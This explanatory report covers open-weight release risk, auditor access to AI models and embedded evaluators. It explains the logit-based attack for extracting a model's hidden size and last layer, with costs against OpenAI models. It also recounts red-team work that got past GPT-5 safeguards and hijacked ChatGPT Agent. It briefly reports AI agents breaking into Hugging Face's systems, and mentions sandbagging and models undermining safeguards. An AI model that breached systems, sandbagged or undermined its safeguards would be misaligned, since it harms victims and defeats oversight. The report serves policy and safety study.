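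The cybersecurity results soon became outdated. In 2025, every model in the study scored zero on simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes a different simulated attack with 32 steps. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

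### How much a release adds

A model may be able to help with a crime without making it any easier than it already was, so Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and existing technology such as web search. They checked seven published studies of misuse against their six-step test and found that six of the studies were incomplete. The table shows how they applied the test to automated searches for software flaws.

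| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have fuzzers and free penetration testing tools |
| Existing defences | Layers of protection, searches by the defenders themselves, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding at this with an open model |
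| Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them, and better models don't greatly change the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Since then, open models have become much better at the work. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The model took security fixes that were public in Firefox's code but hadn't yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Anyone could read the fixes because Firefox is open source, and no company could block an attacker from using the model because its weights are public.

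The marginal risk is therefore probably higher than in 2024, but nobody can say how much higher without knowing what the same attacker could do with a closed model. A closed model's developer can watch for misuse, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that developers could reliably tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's. A good experiment would have people attempt the same attack with an open model and with the best closed model, leaving the closed model's safeguards on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

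In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had already added considerable risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent. The models made such images easier for non-experts to produce, and many could run on a phone.

The test can also miss the effect of many small steps. Suppose the best open model scores 80 on a scale of dangerous ability where 100 is the level everyone fears, and ten developers in turn each release a model two points better than the last. Each can truthfully say it added only two points, but the last model scores 100. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem in their own approach and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that their test isn't a complete basis for deciding on a release, because it leaves out benefits and any dangers nobody has thought of.

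### Why AI misuse can be harder to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should choose as if her decision applied to the whole field, which would rule out the ten developers' reasoning.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed their objections from software security, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy didn't provide security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that the delay was pointless.

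Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments suit software flaws better than AI. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. AI misuse often exploits how people deal with one another. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. They succeeded because people trust a familiar voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. A program might detect the fake voice, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls and handle the false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection.

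Shevlane and Dafoe also consider who would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. For weights, these are mainly people who can't afford to train a model. The defenders are often large technology companies with their own AI researchers, so they may need publication less. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They don't count the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

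Supporters of publication reply that defenders need the same models to prepare. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help people develop defenses against such text, and the model was also useful for detecting it. But when the team discarded the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. Kapoor and colleagues argue more broadly that the safeguards on closed models also fail, so nobody should assume a closed release is safe.

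Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is also weaker when AI is used to attack software. A flaw that a model finds in a program is like any other and a patch removes it, so the defender's main problem is acting quickly enough. Their argument is stronger for fraud and biology, where there may be no quick or cheap remedy.

### What openness still gives

Research benefits a great deal from released weights. Many of the experiments on gradients and activations used models with public weights, such as Gemma and Qwen, and AISI needs such models for some of its safety research. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent researchers could study a system close to the most capable ones. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, which can make experiments impossible to repeat. But Kapoor and colleagues add that some questions, such as how a model acquired a bias, also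 require the training data, which most open releases leave out.

A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Criminals benefit just as much from that permanence. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, instead of leaving this to a few companies.

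Outside testers' findings about safeguards mostly protect later models. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the effects of filtering, which may lead to better filters. Developers can apply those filters to the next model, but can't use them to remove knowledge from one that people have already downloaded. This benefit comes much more slowly than that of a software patch, which can protect existing users within days.

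### Where developers and governments stand

A 2023 executive order required the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting the weights then available, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

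The US government now tests both open and closed models, but its cyber reviews concentrate on closed ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a new voluntary White House framework covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones so far. The European Union partly exempts open models from its AI Act. Britain's AISI says releasing models with dangerous abilities poses a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but it also lists benefits and recommends combining safety measures.

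Governments can test a model between its launch and the release of its weights. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers could use the model from 16 July, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest leading models. But The Decoder reports that it was the best open-weight model so far at cyber tasks, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits. The eleven days between the two dates were enough time to issue a warning, but neither government could easily have made a Chinese company delay the release.

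Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues for openness on practical grounds. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026, and he says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, thinks this is overstated. He argues that the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is convincing for organisations with the staff to run their own models, but much less so for a hospital with an old system and no security team.

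OpenAI took a position between the two with gpt-oss, releasing the weights after its tests suggested the model would add little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes a similar scale, reserving the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones. But if open models keep trailing closed ones, few will undergo those tests, even as they become more capable.

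### How many months withholding buys

A developer gains less by withholding a model's weights the sooner someone else publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many tests, while AISI measures cyber ability alone.

| Source | Ability | Period | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
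| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from the simulated network attack, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved.

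AISI's figures suggest the gap has narrowed, but the general gap measured by Epoch AI has widened slightly, and its October figure for cyber is at the upper end of AISI's July range. The tests differ too much to show a clear trend. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says Epoch AI and CAISI test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

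Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so if the gap of four to seven months held, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between August and November. AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances.

A developer whose model is no better than existing open ones gains almost nothing by withholding it. The developer of a leading model can give defenders several months by withholding it, but not all of them can use the time. By November, open-source maintainers had apparently patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though many of the reports were recent. A bank that patches its systems within days gains much more from the delay than a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports. Where no patch exists, as with a criminal imitating an executive's voice, the delay only postpones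 the harm unless companies use the time to change how they verify callers.

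## Giving auditors access without giving it to everyone

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer can let a few people study a model without publishing anything. Anthropic did this for defenders when it limited Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, who only needed to use the model. An auditor may need to look inside it, and she might copy, remember or pass on what she sees. The developer has to work out how much she can learn without being able to take the model.

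### Interfaces, secure rooms and legal duties

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal protections that let an auditor study a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer can combine all of them.

| Protection | What the auditor can do | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Run probes, gradient attacks and fine-tuning from her own office, as far as the interface allows | Weights, pieced together from many answers |
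| Secure room | Use any white-box method directly | Ideas she remembers, and files if she gets past the security |
| Legal duties | Nothing new, but the developer has less reason to refuse her access | Anything, though she risks punishment |

With an interface, the auditor sends in a program, such as one that trains a probe on the model's activations, and the developer's computers run it and return the result. OpenAI offered a limited version of this when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. Under another proposal, the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, develops her tests on those, and then submits them to run on the real model and data.

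An interface can still reveal the weights if an auditor can query it enough times. Suppose one unit multiplies two activations by two weights and adds the results. An auditor asks for the activations and the total in two conversations. The activations are 1 and 2 and the total is 8 in the first conversation, and they are 3 and 1 with a total of 9 in the second. The only weights that fit both are 2 and 3. Neither answer alone would have revealed them, and an honest auditor might have good reasons to ask for both. A real unit may have thousands of weights, but an automatic test can easily run thousands of conversations.

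Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction, but think giving an auditor a small subset of the weights would probably be safe. A rule against sharing weights can therefore block safe requests while still allowing reconstruction. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone rule on the objections. In 2024, they considered it an open research problem to design an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

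An auditor who works in a secure room at the developer's offices can use methods that an interface doesn't support yet. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A well-run room protects the model's weights fairly well, because nobody can memorise billions of them. But an auditor could easily remember a training method that a competitor would like to know.

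Legal duties are the main protection against that sort of leak. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts. Their contracts specify what they must keep secret, and their firms train them to handle it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also sets rules on conflicts of interest, which regulators enforce. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without similar laws, AI companies could hold outside auditors to such duties as firmly as they hold their own employees.

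### How a model's answers reveal its size

Even an ordinary customer can sometimes learn about a model's internals. Before a language model chooses its next word, it scores every word or word part in its vocabulary. Each score is a weighted total of the activations in the model's last hidden layer, which are far fewer than the scores. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to work out the number of these activations from the scores.

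Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden layer of two units. The score for word A is the first activation, and the score for B is the second. C's score is their sum, D's is twice the first minus the second, and E's is the first plus three times the second. An attacker who knows none of this sends three prompts and sees these scores:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
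| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The third row is twice the first row plus the second. This would be very unlikely with five hidden units, but with two, every row the model can produce is some mixture of the first two. The attacker therefore keeps sending prompts until every new row is a mixture of earlier ones. The number of rows that weren't mixtures of earlier ones is the size of the hidden layer.

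Real scores contain rounding errors, so the researchers looked for the point where new rows added almost nothing. The public model Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 hidden units, and their method estimated 2,047 after slightly more than 2,048 prompts. A similar calculation recovers the last layer's weights, up to a transformation that the attacker can't determine. This is because different last layers can produce the same scores if the earlier layers differ to match.

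No commercial service that the researchers knew of showed every score. OpenAI's showed the probabilities of the five most likely words, but it also let customers raise the scores of words they chose. With each query, an attacker could push four new words into the top five and compare them with a fifth word that stayed there. Reading the scores of a 100,000-word vocabulary this way would take 25,000 queries for each prompt. An attacker who wants only the layer's size needs the scores of slightly more words than the layer has units.

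With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

| Model | Size of hidden layer | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

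OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, for example, not letting customers adjust scores and see probabilities in the same query. This restriction makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because an attacker can still infer the scores from how much adjustment it takes to change the model's answer. Removing the adjustment altogether would have inconvenienced customers who used it to control a model's wording.

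The last layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to recover the layer before it. Still, two features that each looked harmless had together revealed something OpenAI wanted to keep secret. An interface for auditors has to offer much more than word probabilities, so it is harder to predict what its answers reveal in combination.

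An attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the original may not need its weights. She can train a smaller model on a large model's answers, a practice called distillation, which *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) treats as a use of model stealing. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Selling access to a model therefore already carries some risk of copying, and a developer should use that risk as the baseline when judging the risk from an auditor.

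### What OpenAI showed outside testers in 2025

Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that outside audits of leading commercial models had mostly been black-box. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave some outside testers more access to GPT-5. It provided early versions of the model, let organisations studying biology and hacking test it with and without its safeguards, and let several others read its written reasoning.

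Britain's AISI had some of the deepest access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models with some safeguards removed, unpublished prototypes of the safeguards, and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for misuse. It also switched off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of testing.

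Some of these failures would have been much harder to find without the extra access, which supports premise 1. Near the end of testing, developing an attack that got past every safeguard took so many suspicious attempts that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and fail as often as it liked, so its success rate would overstate the danger from an ordinary customer.

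The American agency CAISI got useful results with less access. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped it understand the system's design, and it later attacked the released product. It found two flaws that looked useless because other protections blocked them, then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time and let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

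The access in these two accounts was grey-box, with some outside-the-box information, because it did not include a closed model's weights, activations or gradients. For its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It said few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise to repeat the work.

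OpenAI also controlled what testers could publish. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its standard terms treated anything a tester found using an unreleased model as confidential.

### Auditors inside the companies in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers from two non-profits investigated. Two of them were from METR, which evaluates leading AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually got six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

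Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model would not have caught the problem, because it arose earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Whether that causes harm also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can learn from the weights. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

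Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

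OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, another non-profit research group, will have six weeks from early December. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table also includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with more limited access to Anthropic.

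| Evaluator | Developer | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk assessors can see | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Code, training data and training records; queries to selected models, including unfinished versions | Redactions; remarks by staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
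| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; internal tests and transcripts | Redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will also assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run by querying versions of the model from different stages and using training and monitoring records. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study the internals of OpenAI's models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an outside assessment.

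These arrangements mostly add outside-the-box access. That may be a sensible priority, since black-box methods have often matched or beaten white-box ones at exposing planted secrets, and training records can reveal things that neither would. It is more worrying that Transluce's terms don't mention fine-tuning, which worked best in AISI's game with sandbagging models. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what OpenAI refused.

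### Who decides how much an auditor sees

Anthropic's commitment to METR uses Anthropic employees' access as the standard for METR's. If an employee doing similar work can open a document, METR has grounds to ask why it can't. OpenAI's agreements instead list what each assessor may examine, so an assessor has to know what to request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

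Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Anthropic says it promised there to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording would cover both an auditor with full access to the weights and one who could only send queries. The accord is voluntary, so a company that gave its auditors very little access would face criticism at most.

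The European Union's AI Act lets a public body choose the evaluator, whereas the accord leaves that choice to the company. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Source code is only outside-the-box information, and the article doesn't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, so how deep an evaluation could go depends on how broadly the Commission interprets "technical means".

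### Few auditors, chosen by the companies they audit

Six people can't read everything a company building leading AI models produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they would spend most of their time just keeping up. He has seen security audits in which two people found real problems wherever they had time to look but left the rest of the system unexamined. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures developed over decades.

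A small team can still do useful work if it tests specific claims. Apollo will examine four, including whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards and whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about doing so. Evidence against any of them would matter even if Apollo read only a fraction of OpenAI's records. This approach is much weaker at finding problems that nobody has thought of. Talking to staff helps find them, as Von Arx says, but Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can suggest others, and if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

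Dependence on the developer is harder to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Business ties add to the problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

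The new agreements include some safeguards against this. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are better than the ones OpenAI described in 2025, when testers needed its approval to publish. But OpenAI may still withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether those reasons were genuine. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets the standards for financial audits and punishes conflicts of interest.

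### Whether auditors add much risk of a leak

Every additional person with access could leak something, on purpose or by losing control of an account. This added risk matters less when many people already have access. Suppose 1,000 employees know a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak is about 9.5%, and six equally careful auditors would raise it to about 9.6%. If only 20 employees knew the secret, the same six auditors would raise the chance from 0.20% to 0.26%, an increase of 30%. A company therefore has a better case for withholding a secret from auditors when only a handful of its staff know it than when half the company does.

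Casper and colleagues think that auditors may be less of a risk than employees, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. That argument works for ideas, which employees take with them to new jobs. A leak of the weights would be more damaging and permanent, but an auditor rarely needs her own copy. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers removes much of that danger and still allows white-box tests.

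### Evidence that only the auditor sees

Readers of an audit can't check evidence that the developer has removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

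The explanation is plausible, and it is another form of premise 3. Evidence of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help an outsider check METR's conclusions, but it would also help a competitor copy the methods. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence, and another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

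METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to take its word. That is much better than an audit with unmarked gaps, but it doesn't let anyone test METR's reasoning. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the evaluators and OpenAI's managers will see the evidence, though the committee still belongs to OpenAI's foundation. A stronger check would be for a second evaluator, chosen by a government or another outside body, to examine the same unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees.
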